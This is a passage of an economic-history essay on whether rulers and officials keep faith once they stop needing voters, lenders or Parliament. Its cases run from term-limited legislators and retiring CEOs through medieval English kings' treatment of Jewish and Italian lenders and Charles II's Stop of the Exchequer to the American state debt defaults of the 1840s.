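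Fouirnaies and Hall avoid the problem by comparing each politician with himself over time. They collected about 780,000 bills and 16 million votes from American state legislatures with limits of three terms or more, and measured how many bills each member sponsored, how much committee work he had and how often he voted. In a legislator's final permitted term, an index of the three fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to colleagues in the same chamber who could still run. Those colleagues were less senior, so the comparison exaggerates the fall if newcomers improve fastest. But comparisons with legislators in states without term limits gave consistent results. Some of the fall in committee work may come from parties, which hand out committee seats and may prefer to give them to members who will face the voters again, but that cannot easily explain why departing members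 missed more votes.

Legislators who could not run again did not change how they voted. They became neither more extreme nor more moderate, and their ratings from interest groups on issues such as abortion, guns and taxes showed no clear pattern. They may have been voting their convictions all along, or voters may have known too little about their positions to put any pressure on them. Research on retiring members of the United States Congress also suggests that effort falls, but the findings on how they vote are mixed. Some studies found that they voted less often but much as before, and others found that they voted more sincerely.

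Many of these politicians still had a political future after their last term. A state legislator may run for another office, and then needs voters, donors and his party as much as before. In Fouirnaies and Hall's 2018 draft, effort dropped most among legislators who never sought office again, so an average over all departing members understates how much effort falls once politicians no longer need that support. Party ties should restrain those who do not run again, since a governor's successor may be from the same party, but they did not always do so. In their working paper, Besley and Case found that the Democratic party appeared to suffer at the polls after a governor's last term.

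Even so, the changes are modest compared with those in the laboratory, where cooperation almost disappears in the last round. A governor who cannot run again spends about 5 percent more. Courts, legislatures and the press can still restrain him, so he is only partly the stronger party, and some of the difference may come from motives unrelated to re-election. The electoral studies cannot separate the effects of these restraints and motives.

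### Executives near retirement

A chief executive about to retire faces a similar temptation. Research spending lowers this year's profit, on which his bonus may depend, and much of its benefit comes after he has gone. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, studied companies in research-intensive industries and found that chief executives spent less on research in their final years in office. Share ownership reduced the effect, presumably because it gave them a stake in the company's future.

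Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, dispute this reading. They attribute most of the change in research spending around a departure to poor performance, since a company in trouble may both cut its research and lose its chief executive. The same problem arises with a ruler whose treasury is empty. Boards may also anticipate the temptation to cut research before retirement. Cheng (2004), in *R&D Expenditures and CEO Compensation*, found that changes in pay followed changes in research spending more closely when a chief executive was approaching retirement. Where boards link pay to research in this way, steady spending in an executive's last years is weak evidence that he would have maintained it without the incentive.

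## Replacement: medieval kings and their lenders

An official at his term limit stops needing voters on a known date, but a ruler can stop needing a particular lender at any time if another source of money appears. A ruler may break his promise to a lender who has been replaced but could still lend, or to one who has no money left. If replacement caused the breach, the ruler should have had or expected a new source of money beforehand, and should have managed without the old lender afterwards. Between about 1190 and 1345, the kings of England drew money from Jewish lenders, Italian bankers and Parliament, and they broke with both the Jewish lenders and the Italian bankers.

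### Taxing lenders or seizing their capital

Veitch argued that a medieval king would keep paying his lenders as long as he expected to borrow more than he paid in interest. Barzel points out that no lender can keep handing over more than he gets back forever, so a king who only borrows from him will eventually repudiate the debt. Barzel argues that the king may still have a reason to keep paying if he also profits from the lender's business with other people.

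English kings profited from the Church's ban on usury, meaning interest of any kind. They generally enforced the ban on Christians, but it did not cover loans from Jews to Christians. Jewish lenders therefore faced little competition and could charge as much as two pence in the pound a week, or 43 percent a year. The king took part of this in tax, while borrowers blamed the lenders for the high rates. If the king seized the bonds, which were the borrowers' written promises to repay, he could collect the sums lent but no further interest.

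Suppose the bonds are worth £10,000 and the king could earn 10 percent a year by putting seized money into his own projects. Seizure is then worth £1,000 a year to him, and he protects his lenders as long as their taxes bring in more than that. If an urgent need such as a war makes ready money worth 20 percent a year to him, he will seize the bonds unless the taxes exceed £2,000. Competition from rival lenders can also lead him to seize the bonds, because it lowers the interest that the taxed lenders can charge and so reduces the tax he collects from them.

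Barzel checked the theory against English history. Jews paid heavy taxes, lent mostly to the king's subjects rather than to the king, and charged more than lenders in Italy and Spain. He could not test the effect of urgent need because nobody knows what return a medieval king could get on his money. He admits that the rest of his evidence is patchy.

### From protection to expulsion

Koyama (2010), in *The political economy of expulsion*, follows the English arrangement from beginning to end. In the mid-thirteenth century England had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in a population of about four million. In March 1190 attackers in York massacred the city's Jews, apparently to burn records of debts. The massacre cost Richard I revenue, and from 1194 his government required Jewish lenders to record every loan and keep a copy in an official chest. A royal office, the Exchequer of the Jewry, kept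 the records, judged disputes and made borrowers pay. The chests protected the lenders, but they also showed the king how much each lender owned.

The Exchequer gave the king a reason to keep the lenders solvent, but it did not restrain him when he wanted a large sum at once. The Jews had almost no leverage. They could not refuse a tallage, a tax the king imposed at will, and they could not move their business elsewhere. When Elias of London, a leader of the community, asked in 1254 for permission to leave the country, Henry III refused.

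In the 1230s Henry usually set tallages of about £3,000 and gave the Jewish community several years to pay. In the early 1240s he demanded £13,333, and in 1244, before the Jews had finished paying, another £40,000. If people failed to pay, his sheriffs took them to the Tower of London. The historian Robert Stacey estimates that by 1258 the crown had taken about half of what English Jews owned in 1240 (*Parliamentary Negotiation and the Expulsion of the Jews from England*, 1997, as summarised by Eunice Noh in 2025).

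Barzel links these seizures to the arrival of rival lenders, since Italian merchants had been lending in England since 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. Koyama puts more weight on Henry's need for money. Parliament had refused him new taxes since 1237, and he was fighting in France and helping to pay for the pope's war against the emperor. Need seems the better explanation, because Henry was using up a source of money he still relied on. The Italians served the king, the Church and a few great men, so the knights who borrowed from Jews could not easily turn to them, and Barzel himself presumes that the king did not tax Italian lending.

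Henry III's taxes on Jewish lenders, called tallages, made the lenders less useful to the crown. To pay the tallages, lenders called in loans early and sold bonds at a discount, often to courtiers, who seized the land if borrowers could not pay. Landowners who lost estates this way turned against the lending system. During the civil war of the 1260s, rebels massacred Jews in London, Worcester, Canterbury and elsewhere and broke open the chests that held loan records. From 1268 Parliament repeatedly asked the king to curb Jewish lending. By the 1270s tallages were bringing in so little that Edward I, Henry's son, had less to lose by giving them up.

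In 1275 Parliament paid Edward I to forbid Jews to lend at interest. In Koyama's account, he received in return a duty of 6 shillings and 8 pence on every sack of exported wool. Stacey ties the ban to another grant, a subsidy that Parliament voted that November. VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I* puts the yield of the new customs duty, which also covered hides, at around £10,000 a year. Koyama puts its total value at £81,000, which can hardly be a yearly sum, since the crown's ordinary income was about £40,000.

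| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Taxes on Jews before 1241 (Stacey) | £2,000 a year |
| Taxes on Jews, 1241–1258 (Stacey) | £4,000 a year |
| Customs duty from 1275 (VoxEU) | about £10,000 a year |
| Parliamentary tax of 1290 (Koyama) | £116,000, once |

Edward told the Jews to live by trade instead, but only a few prospered at it, and some went on lending illegally. In 1285 he considered licensing them to lend again under strict controls.

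Edward I returned from Gascony, his territory in south-western France, in 1289, owing £110,000 to his Italian bankers. In June 1290 he ordered his sheriffs to seal the chests, the usual preparation for a tallage, which would have raised a few thousand pounds. Stacey infers from this procedure that Edward did not yet intend to expel anyone. In July the knights representing the shires in Parliament agreed to a tax of one fifteenth of people's movable property, on condition that the Jews left England. On 18 July Edward ordered every Jew in the country, about 2,000 people by then, to leave by 1 November.

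Parliament insisted on expelling the Jews because it did not trust the king. Edward was known for going back on his word, and he and his father had both licensed the sale of Jewish debts to courtiers after promising to stop it. As long as Jews remained in England, he could let them lend again and tax the proceeds. Parliament was the weaker party because nobody could make Edward keep his promise once he had the tax, and it protected itself by harming people who had no say in the bargain.

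### Italian bankers or Parliament

Veitch held that Italian bankers had replaced the Jews. Veitch compared the Italians' wool purchases, which exceeded £23,000 in a typical year of the late thirteenth century, with an estimate that all Jewish wealth in 1274 was at most £6,000. That estimate looks low, because Edward seized Jewish bonds worth £20,000 in 1290.

Koyama rejects this account. The Italians did not settle permanently in England and lent only to a tiny elite, so they did not take over the Jews' customers. Koyama also criticises Veitch for treating the expulsion as a repudiation of royal debts, since Edward did not owe the Jewish lenders money. The king never collected on most of the bonds he seized, and he gave the houses of prominent Jews to his supporters. In Koyama's view, parliamentary taxation replaced taxes on Jewish lending, and the king could get it only by giving up those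 taxes.

The two bargains support Koyama on the main point, since Parliament itself attached the condition. The customs duty of 1275 gave Edward a lasting income, which reduced his need for tallages in every later year. The tax of 1290, however, was a single payment, and it did not make the Jews less useful to him than they had been in June, when he was about to tax them again. Koyama calculates that they were still worth more to him than the property he took. The tax raised his gain from breaking with them, so Parliament came closer to buying the break than to replacing the Jews as a source of income.

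Italian bankers were still involved. The Riccardi, a banking company from Lucca in Tuscany, collected the customs duty and lent Edward money against it, so he did not have to wait for the revenue. Together, Parliament and the bankers gave him a large sum at short notice, as the tallages once had.

### Religion, law and the people expelled

Religious hostility is the main rival explanation. Robin Mundill, who wrote a history of the expulsion, emphasises an illness in 1287 that turned Edward towards God. Reviews in History's *England's Jewish Solution* reports his view that the problem was the Jews' refusal to become Christians, although they were becoming merchants. Koyama replies that hostility was much older than 1290 and so cannot explain why the expulsion happened then. He adds that pious kings should have been glad to see Jews leave or convert, but Henry III forbade them to leave and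 the crown took converts' property. This is good evidence about Henry but weaker evidence about Edward, because the refusals to let Jews leave date from the 1240s and 1250s, and the crown stopped taking all of a convert's property in 1280.

Money does not easily explain Parliament's side of the bargain either. The ban of 1275 had stopped new interest but left old debts standing, so knights still had a grievance. Even so, Stacey finds it puzzling that they paid the largest tax in medieval England to remove fewer than 2,000 impoverished people. Many of the creditors who took the knights' land were Christian courtiers, and Queen Eleanor dealt in Jewish debts. Hostility to Jews probably explains in part why the knights agreed to pay so much, and also why Parliament did not ask the king to expel the courtiers.

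*Banishing Usury* (Dorin 2015) shows that from the middle of the thirteenth century, rulers across western Europe expelled foreigners who lent at interest, most of them Christians from northern Italy. In 1274 the Church commanded rulers everywhere to do the same. Dorin argues that officials and lawyers spread the practice from place to place and extended it to other groups, notably the Jews. Edward had already expelled the Jews of Gascony in 1287. These precedents help to explain why Parliament and the king settled on expulsion in 1290, when earlier kings had fined, taxed and imprisoned. They do not explain why Edward agreed to it that July, after preparing a tallage in June.

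France is often the second example of replacement. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in the kingdom on 22 July 1306. Philip IV had the Jews arrested, took their possessions and gave them a month to leave on pain of death. In 1307 he also seized the property of the Knights Templar, a crusading order that had become a major lender in France. Barzel notes that both seizures came after Italian lenders had gained a large role in French finance.

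The order of events fits replacement, but Barzel considers the French records too thin to test his theory. Philip also had reason to seize whatever he could because he was short of money, and had cut the silver in his coins by as much as two-thirds to pay for his wars. Johnson and Koyama give religion a larger role, arguing that medieval rulers persecuted minorities when it strengthened their own religious standing. The charge against the Templars was heresy. A later French king let the Jews return about a decade after the expulsion, which would be odd if the Italians had replaced them.

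All these explanations concern lenders, but most of the people Edward and Philip drove out were probably not important lenders. The historian Julie Mell goes further in *The Myth of the Medieval Jewish Moneylender*, arguing that most medieval Jews did not live by moneylending at all. English tax records also suggest that major lenders were few. Koyama cites Stacey's finding that three individuals paid half of one tallage, and an estimate that by the 1270s the great majority of English Jews were poor. The king depended on a few rich families but treated the whole community as his property. The statute of 1275, as translated in The National Archives' *Jews in England in 1290*, made every Jew over seven wear a yellow badge and every Jew over twelve, women as well as men, pay the king a yearly tax. The writer Ishori Haparchi was training to be a doctor when Philip's men came. He remembered being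 "torn from the house of study" and wandering from country to country. People like him had been protected because others were useful to the king, and they lost that protection when those others did.

### The Riccardi in 1294

Edward broke with the Riccardi in 1294, after he asked them for money to pay his armies in the new war with France and they had none to give. Since 1272 the company had handled about £20,000 a year for him, roughly half his ordinary income, and he had usually owed it £10,000 to £20,000. He took the customs away from the Riccardi, seized their wool and the debts others owed them, and recovered around £50,000.

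According to the VoxEU article, the bankers failed Edward because they kept little cash and the other Italian companies they normally borrowed from had little to lend. In the early 1290s the pope was calling in tax money he had deposited with these companies, and the French king was extracting large sums from them. Edward had been counting on a papal tax for a crusade, and the other companies were to deliver £66,667 of it to the Riccardi on his behalf. Most of that probably existed only as entries in their books. The Riccardi therefore owed Edward a great deal, but he also owed them a great deal, and they believed a new settlement of accounts would nearly clear their debt. The company finally failed in 1300 (Del Punta 2019, *Italian Firms in Late Medieval England and their Bankruptcy*).

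Edward had no replacement ready, as the interest on his new loans shows. Bell, Brooks and Moore calculate in *Interest in Medieval accounts* (2009) that he had been borrowing at about 15 percent a year before the break. A loan from merchants of Asti in 1297 eventually cost him 46 percent a year, and a short one from another Italian almost 150 percent. He raised as much as £280,000 in taxes during the war, which contributed to a constitutional crisis (Bell, Brooks and Moore, 2019). By 1299 he had found new bankers, the Frescobaldi of Florence. When news of the connection caused a run on their bank, he promised them £10,000 in compensation.

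The Riccardi fell because they could no longer lend. Edward still needed a banker, but he could now gain more by seizing the Riccardi's property than by borrowing from them. By contrast, Philip II of Spain's bankers could still lend to him, and he settled with them after each default.

### The Bardi and Peruzzi

By the 1330s the crown's chief lenders were two other Florentine companies, the Bardi and the Peruzzi. Russell (1918) examined the royal records of their dealings with Edward III in *The societies of the Bardi and the Peruzzi*. In 1329 the Bardi agreed to supply £20 a day for the king's household. They also paid for jewels, pensions, a dowry and the lions in the Tower. Russell put the two companies' loans to Edward at £359,600 in all, mostly for his wars with Scotland and France.

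While Edward needed the two companies, the Bardi and the Peruzzi, he protected them even when he was short of money. In 1337 he had other Italian merchants arrested but exempted the partners of the Bardi and the Peruzzi. On 6 May 1339 he revoked his creditors' assignments (rights to collect particular royal revenues) and stopped the fees of officials who had other means of support. He spared the assignments for the defence of Scottish castles and towns and those held by the two companies, which were still financing his war. Seven weeks later he restored the assignments of William de la Pole, an English merchant, on the ground that de la Pole could not otherwise go on supplying him.

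The companies soon lost this favour. By July 1341 Edward was granting them revenues "for relief of their estate", which their payments on his behalf had much depressed. In 1342 he appointed commissioners to examine their accounts. Between 1343 and 1345 several partners were in prison over sums they owed the king, although he admitted that he owed them more. His officials acknowledged a debt of £50,493 to the Bardi for the period from December 1338 to July 1340. Russell found a single payment towards it, of £150, but also found that Edward took over some of the Bardi's own debts and that the Peruzzi received £6,475, so the default was not quite total. Edward never denied that he owed the money, so in the terms used here he defaulted but did not repudiate. Hunt points out in *A New Look at the Dealings of the Bardi and Peruzzi* that the king's commissioners cut the claims down and that he then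 failed to pay what remained.

English merchants may have helped push the Italians out. Russell suspects a conspiracy among them, and by 1347 a group under Walter de Chiriton had undertaken to settle the king's debt to the Peruzzi. But the Italians were in trouble before then. In 1341 depositors in Naples rushed to withdraw their money from Florentine banks, and several smaller companies failed at once. It is more likely that Edward dropped the Bardi and the Peruzzi because they had little left to lend, and that English merchants filled the gap. He had done much to drain their funds by not repaying his loans, much as Henry III had ruined the Jewish lenders by taxing them.

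How far Edward III's default ruined the two companies is a separate question. *Giovanni Villani on the Failure of the Bardi* (Benham 1916) reprints a passage in which Villani, a Florentine chronicler, wrote that Edward owed the Bardi 900,000 gold florins and the Peruzzi 600,000, and was "unable to pay" because of his war. At the official rate of three shillings to the florin, the two debts came to £225,000, more than five times the English crown's ordinary yearly income under Edward I.

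Hunt argues that the companies never had the means to lend on such a scale. He calculates that the Peruzzi made an average profit of about 13,000 florins a year between 1300 and 1324, so the debt Villani reports would equal 46 years of profit. The companies lent deposits as well as their own money, but Hunt finds that even their combined resources were too small. He also thinks they could have recovered part of their loans in ways that the government's ledgers did not record.

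Even Russell, who accepted much higher estimates of the loans, did not blame Edward alone. The king of Naples owed each company 100,000 florins. Philip VI of France had arrested the companies' agents and made them buy their release with huge loans. In 1343 a Florentine crowd burned the Bardi's palaces, at a cost of more than 60,000 florins. Edward's default may still have done more damage than any other single event, but if Hunt is right about the size of the loans, it accounts for less of the collapse than Villani believed. The Bardi failed in January 1345 and paid their creditors about 30 percent of what they owed, and the Peruzzi paid about 20 percent. In 1391 the English crown closed its account with the Bardi by forgiving whatever they still owed the king.

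## Needing money and needing a particular partner: Charles II, his bankers and Parliament

When Edward I broke with the Riccardi, he still needed a banker, but they had no money left to lend him. Charles II of England, who reigned from 1660 to 1685, did something similar to his bankers in 1672. For the last four years of his reign, he also governed without Parliament, which had supplied him with far more money than the bankers had.

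### How the bankers lent

London's bankers in the 1660s were goldsmiths. Customers left money with them at 6 percent interest and could get it back within five days. The bankers lent it to the king, who paid up to 10 percent. William Shaw, who edited the Treasury's records for publication, explains the system in British History Online's *Introduction* (1908). Each lender received a claim on a particular tax, such as one month's customs duties about a year ahead. The Exchequer, the office that received and paid out the king's money, registered these claims by date and paid them in that order as the taxes came in. It paid them all until 1672, and the bankers lent again.

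From 1669 the Treasury also issued payment orders without receiving loans in return. It gave them to the navy, the army and the royal household instead of cash, and officials used them to pay suppliers or sold them to bankers. The Treasury had already pledged the taxes behind these orders to lenders for a year or more ahead. Some orders were for £10,000 each, so hardly anyone but a banker could buy them.

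On 5 January 1672 Charles suspended payment on most of these claims for a year. He was about to go to war with the Dutch, and five days later his Council approved £748,015 for the fleet. He offered 6 percent interest in the meantime and declared that "no person whatsoever shall be defrauded". In December he extended the suspension, which became known as the Stop of the Exchequer, to May 1673. After that he had no need to extend it, because each order was a claim on a particular month's taxes, and he had by then collected and spent them.

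Shaw puts the bankers' share of the suspended debt at a little over £1 million. By 1677 unpaid interest had raised it to about £1.3 million. Charles owed nearly three-quarters of that to three men, Sir Robert Vyner, Edward Backwell and Gilbert Whitehall.

### Whom the king went on paying

Charles exempted claims on the subsidy, a tax Parliament had recently voted, and claims on the sale of old Crown rents. Some other lenders got their money too. In the half-year from Easter to Michaelmas (29 September) 1672, the Exchequer repaid £78,000 of loans, compared with £234,000 in the same months of 1671. About £26,000 of this went to Sir Stephen Fox, the paymaster of the army. Another £22,000 went to the financier Sir John Banks, including £17,500 he had lent in June 1672, five months after the Stop. Charles was evidently careful to repay a man still willing to lend.

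But lenders had other protections besides their usefulness. Backwell, one of the three largest victims, received more than £2,300 on his loans against the subsidy. Charles hoped Parliament would pay for the war, so he had good reason not to break the Act that secured those loans. He was also still selling the Crown rents and needed buyers. The Privy Council did not record its debates, so these motives are only inferences.

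Charles's treatment of the merchants is easier to explain, because customs duties were one of his two main sources of revenue and he needed trade to continue. When the bankers stopped paying their customers, merchants could not settle their bills or clear their ships through customs. On 7 January Charles summoned the bankers and told them to release the money that merchants had left with them for safekeeping. He threatened to imprison them if they refused, according to Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History*.

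### Had the bankers run out of money?

Charles needed money more than ever in January 1672, so he still needed loans. At first sight, these bankers could still provide them. The tables in British History Online's *Introduction* to the first part of the same records show loans rising from £122,000 in the year to Michaelmas 1669 to £294,000 the next year and £525,000 the year after.

Payments to the lenders had also risen. In the summer half-year of 1671 they advanced about £250,000, while the Exchequer paid out about £300,000 in repayments, interest and fees. On these figures Charles was already paying out more than he borrowed, the point at which Veitch expected a king to default. The comparison is rough because it includes lenders who were not bankers and leaves out the cash that bankers gave departments for their payment orders.

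Those orders were also becoming hard to sell. One household official, the Treasurer of the Chamber, still held £10,200 of them from the years before Michaelmas 1671. Charles said in his declaration that he could not borrow in the usual ways because he had already pledged his revenue. Shaw blames Parliament, which had promised him £1.2 million a year in 1660 but provided taxes that yielded less than £900,000. Later historians blame it less. Roberts (1977), in *The Constitutional Significance of the Financial Settlement of 1690*, cites research showing that Parliament made a genuine effort to reach the promised sum and had nearly done so by 1671.

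The bankers had probably reached the limit of what they would lend on taxes already promised to others, and Charles had no equally large source of money to replace them. Louis XIV of France had agreed to subsidise him in the secret Treaty of Dover of 1670, but between October 1671 and July 1673 the treasurer of the navy received only £182,000 in French money, compared with more than £1 million from the Exchequer. Charles paid for the fleet mostly out of taxes, including those he had promised to the bankers.

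Charles still needed lenders of some kind. Loans made up more than 12 percent of the government's receipts over his reign, and as much as a third in some years, according to *English Government Borrowing, 1660-1688*. This may be why he did not repudiate his debt to the bankers after defaulting on it. In 1674 he provided £140,000 for two years' interest. In 1677 he granted the bankers annuities of 6 percent on the whole debt and required them to pass on shares to their depositors. The annuities were paid from the excise, a tax mainly on beer and other drinks. British History Online's *Introduction* (1909) reports that his new treasurer, the Earl of Danby, was by then borrowing at 8 percent instead of 10. Trade had revived and taxes were bringing in much more.

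The creditors never got their full principal back. Shaw also says, in British History Online's *Introduction Part 1* (1916), that Charles paid the interest until he died, but the bankers who later sued the Crown dated their arrears from 1683. They won the Bankers' Case in the Exchequer court in 1692, lost it on appeal in 1696 and won again in the House of Lords in 1700. Parliament then imposed a compromise. From the end of 1705 the creditors received 3 percent a year on the old debt, and the government could cancel it by paying half, about £664,000. They got nothing for some twenty years of missed interest. Even so, investors valued the new promise. In *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market*, Li (2019) found that buyers of the debt demanded a lower yield once Parliament had authorised payment than they had when Charles was paying.

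### Ruling without Parliament

Parliament had weakened its hold on Charles at the start of his reign, when it granted him the customs and much of the excise for life. Cressey (2017), in *Policy and Power*, retells a story from Samuel Pepys's diary in which the Earl of Southampton, then lord treasurer, advised the king to delay the general pardon for the civil war until he had a revenue he could live on "without resting upon parliaments". Charles gave the pardon first, and his revenue fell short for years, so Parliament could still influence him by offering or refusing extra taxes.

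In March 1681 Charles II dissolved his last Parliament, whose House of Commons wanted to bar his Catholic brother James from the throne. He did not call another before he died in February 1685. The usual explanation is French money. TutorChase, a tutoring company, tells school pupils that Charles relied heavily on French subsidies in these years, which let him bypass Parliament. In March 1681 Louis XIV secretly offered him 5 million livres over three years, which historians usually put at about £385,000, or £128,000 a year.

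That was about a seventh of his ordinary revenue if Shaw is right that the revenue came to only £900,000 a year. But Shaw had accounts for just two half-years, and his estimate is probably too low. The Exchequer's figures leave out money that tax offices spent before it reached the Exchequer, such as the bankers' interest of nearly £80,000 a year. British History Online's *Introduction* to the records of James II's reign puts the average yield of the permanent taxes under James at more than £1.5 million, and Parliament had given James the same ones as Charles. Roberts reports this last point from C. D. Chandaman, the leading modern authority on the revenue, who found that growth in the customs, the excise and the hearth tax (a tax on fireplaces) took the total to £1.6 million. Most of this growth is unlikely to have happened in the few months after Charles died.

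| Charles's finances in his last years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Promised by Louis XIV, 1681–84 | £128,000 a year |
| Ordinary revenue, 1680–85 (Shaw's estimate) | £900,000 a year |
| Yield of the same permanent taxes under James II (Shaw) | over £1,500,000 a year |
| Exchequer payments to the navy in 1680 | £428,000 |
| Exchequer payments to the navy in 1684 | £326,000 |
| Fall in interest-bearing debt, 1679–84 | £700,000 in total |

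Charles also spent less. Shaw calls the cuts more nominal than real, but his own accounts show that the navy received about a quarter less from the Exchequer in 1684 than in 1680. In 1684 Charles abandoned Tangier in North Africa, which had cost him more than £70,000 a year on average. He also left his household servants unpaid and owed them years of wages when he died.

The fall in debt is the best evidence that Charles could have managed without Louis. If he paid off £700,000 in five years, he could have done without the whole French subsidy by repaying his creditors more slowly. Shaw could not rule out that the Treasury had merely moved some of the debt onto the departments' books. But Charles gave up a good deal of revenue by not calling Parliament. In 1678 it had banned imports from France, and only another Act could lift the ban. Shaw cites an estimate that the ban cost the customs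 £1 million over the rest of the reign, more than twice what Louis promised.

The subsidy may have mattered more for its timing. Louis offered it in the month of the dissolution, when Charles could not have known how well the customs would do, and the offer may have given Charles the confidence to act. Above all, Charles needed to stay out of war. The budget for the 1672 fleet equalled nearly six years of French payments. Louis was paying him partly to stay neutral, and neutrality was probably worth more to Charles than the payments.

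### The promises that lapsed

The Triennial Act of 1664 required the king to call a Parliament at least every three years. It replaced an Act of 1641 under which officials, and finally the voters themselves, could hold elections if the king did not. The new Act had no such provision, so the promise would hold only as long as the king had reason to keep it. Under the Act, Charles should have called a Parliament by March 1684, but he did not, and nobody could force him to.

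Charles II's father, Charles I, had also ruled without Parliament, from 1629 to 1640, but Tapsell argues in *The Personal Rule of Charles II, 1681-85* that the two periods differed in nature. One difference was financial. Charles I had to raise money by disputed means, whereas Charles II lived mostly on taxes that Parliament had already voted, so Parliament had given up much of what it might have withheld.

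Charles II also attacked the charters that gave towns the right to run their own affairs. His lawyers argued that London had forfeited its charter by charging illegal market tolls and printing a petition that criticised the king for putting off a session of Parliament. The judges agreed in June 1683, and Charles then appointed the city's officers himself. Many smaller towns gave up their charters without resisting. The new charters usually allowed the king to remove officials he disliked.

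Charles had reason to control the towns because they elected about four-fifths of the House of Commons, and he or his brother James might need a Parliament again. This was therefore not a simple case of a king who no longer needed the towns. London's elected sheriffs also chose its juries, and in 1681 one of these juries had refused to indict the Earl of Shaftesbury, a leader of the Whigs, the party that wanted to exclude James from the throne. Until a Parliament met, the towns' allies could not respond to Charles by refusing him taxes.

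### James II and the people he needed

When James became king in 1685, the remodelled towns helped elect a House of Commons full of Tories, who had defended his right to the throne. In May it unanimously voted him his brother's revenue for life. The Speaker told him that the Commons had attached no bill to protect the Church of England and relied entirely on his word to defend it. The Commons also added duties for five to eight years, which brought his income to nearly £2 million a year. By November members were saying in debate that the government cost no more than £1.3 million. Shaw sees the grants as reckless generosity, but on Chandaman's evidence the Commons could not have known how much the old taxes would grow.

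In November James told Parliament that he had more than doubled the army and would keep Catholic officers whom the law barred from serving. The Commons were still willing to give him £700,000, but they asked him to calm their fears about the officers. He rebuked them and suspended the session before the grant became law, and that Parliament never met for business again.

James had enough money to sustain the quarrel. Newton and the Mint's *Accounts of public income and expenditure for 1687* list more than £2.1 million of revenue. But he depended on Tory landowners, who served as unpaid magistrates, on the clergy, who preached obedience to him, and on his Protestant army officers. He had nowhere near enough people to replace them. Charles had been careful to keep the Tories and the Church on his side while he ruled without Parliament. James dismissed magistrates who would not support his plans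 for Catholics, and in 1688 he prosecuted seven bishops.

When his Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, invaded that November, several of James's senior officers deserted to William, and James fled to France in December. William had his own reasons for invading, above all his struggle with Louis XIV, and James might have kept his throne if William had stayed at home. James's money could not make up for the support he had lost. The Commons had granted James his revenue for life, but at first they let William collect the same taxes for only a few months.

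## The value of future borrowing: American state debts in the 1840s

People who lent to American states in the 1830s could do much less about a default than the bankers whom Charles II stopped paying, who could at least sue the Crown. Between January 1841 and February 1843, eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying interest on their bonds, many of which belonged to investors in Britain and the Netherlands. The Eleventh Amendment to the United States Constitution prevented foreign creditors from suing a state in the federal courts.

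Creditors could not use force or trade either. The defaulting states belonged to a large, integrated economy, so nobody could send warships against a single state or cut off only its trade (English 1996, *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*). The British government was also unwilling to try. Before Mississippi repudiated its debt, the Rothschilds asked Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, to pass on a protest to Washington, but he refused because British buyers of foreign securities "do so at their own risk" (the historian Reginald McGrane, quoted in Lemieux 2012, *The American States’ Debt Crisis of the 1840s*). The states' protection was not quite complete. According to a WFAE radio interview (2015), the former president John Quincy Adams proposed in Congress that the United States should not defend Mississippi if a foreign power sent gunboats to collect, though none did.

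A defaulting state therefore stood to lose little except future loans, so the case is close to a clean test of whether the prospect of losing them is enough to make a borrower pay. The table lists the defaulters, using figures mainly from Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*.

| Defaulter | Debt in 1841 | Main use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | $36.3 million | Canals and railways | Resumed in 1845, with back interest |
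| Maryland | $15.2 million | Canals and railways | Resumed in 1848, with back interest |
| Illinois | $13.5 million | Canals and railways, some banking | Renegotiated |
| Indiana | $12.8 million | Canals and railways, some banking | Renegotiated |
| Michigan | $5.6 million | Canals and railways | Repudiated part, repaid the rest |
| Louisiana | $24.0 million | Banks | Paid part; accounts differ on the rest |
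| Arkansas | $2.7 million | Banks | Decades in default; accounts differ on how much it repaid |
| Mississippi | $7.0 million | Banks | Repudiated all of it |
| Florida | $4.0 million | Banks | Repudiated all of it |

Wallis and colleagues count Louisiana and Arkansas among five states that repudiated debt, and say that Louisiana never paid interest on $21 million of bonds it had issued for three banks. Weidenmier (2004), following English, says in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* that both states renegotiated and repaid most of what they owed. The same three economists, Grinath, Wallis and Sylla, counted only four repudiating states in an earlier paper, *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure* (1997).

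### Who borrowed again

Most states eventually paid in full although nobody could make them, and English concludes that they did so to keep their access to capital markets. A blog post, Organizations and Markets' *Sovereign States Default, Repudiate; Sun Still Rises* (2011), quotes his main findings. States that repaid borrowed more in the years before the Civil War began in 1861, while most of those that did not repay were unable to borrow. States that had defaulted for a time could borrow again once they settled their old debts, and two states that had repudiated part of their debts could borrow again after paying interest on the remainder for a while.

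That last finding differs from the simple model, in which a lender stops lending after any breach, however small. If lenders forgive a partial repudiation, a state has a reason to keep paying the rest of its debt.

The blog post adds that yields rose on the bonds of every kind of defaulter, but even a state that kept paying had to borrow at a high rate in the worst year. Ohio was in the middle of a canal programme that cost more than $7 million. In May 1842 Barings, a London bank, bought $400,000 of Ohio's 6 percent bonds at 60 percent of their face value, so the state was borrowing at about 10 percent. The money helped Ohio pay the interest due in July, and it went on to finish the canals. Some lenders were still willing to lend to American states, so a state still had something to gain by paying its debts.

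The pattern English found does not prove that states repaid their debts in order to borrow again. Lenders prefer borrowers with a sound tax base, and a state with one could repay its old debts and attract new loans even if its legislators gave no thought to future borrowing when they voted to pay. Investors also did not always distinguish one American government from another, so paying did not give a state a spotless reputation. In 1842 the federal government failed to place a loan in Europe even though it had not defaulted.

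### Taxes, land and banks

Wallis and colleagues attribute the defaults to how each state had planned to service its debt. New York set aside taxes for the purpose when it began the Erie Canal in 1817. Pennsylvania had not taxed land since 1800 and did not want to do so again. It borrowed to build its canals and railways, then borrowed more to pay the interest. When it completed the system in 1835, tolls brought in about $684,000, while interest came to nearly $1.17 million. Pennsylvania adopted a serious property tax only in 1842, the year it defaulted. The tax brought in $480,000 that year and $1.3 million in 1845, when the state resumed payment. Maryland also resumed payment once its property tax was working.

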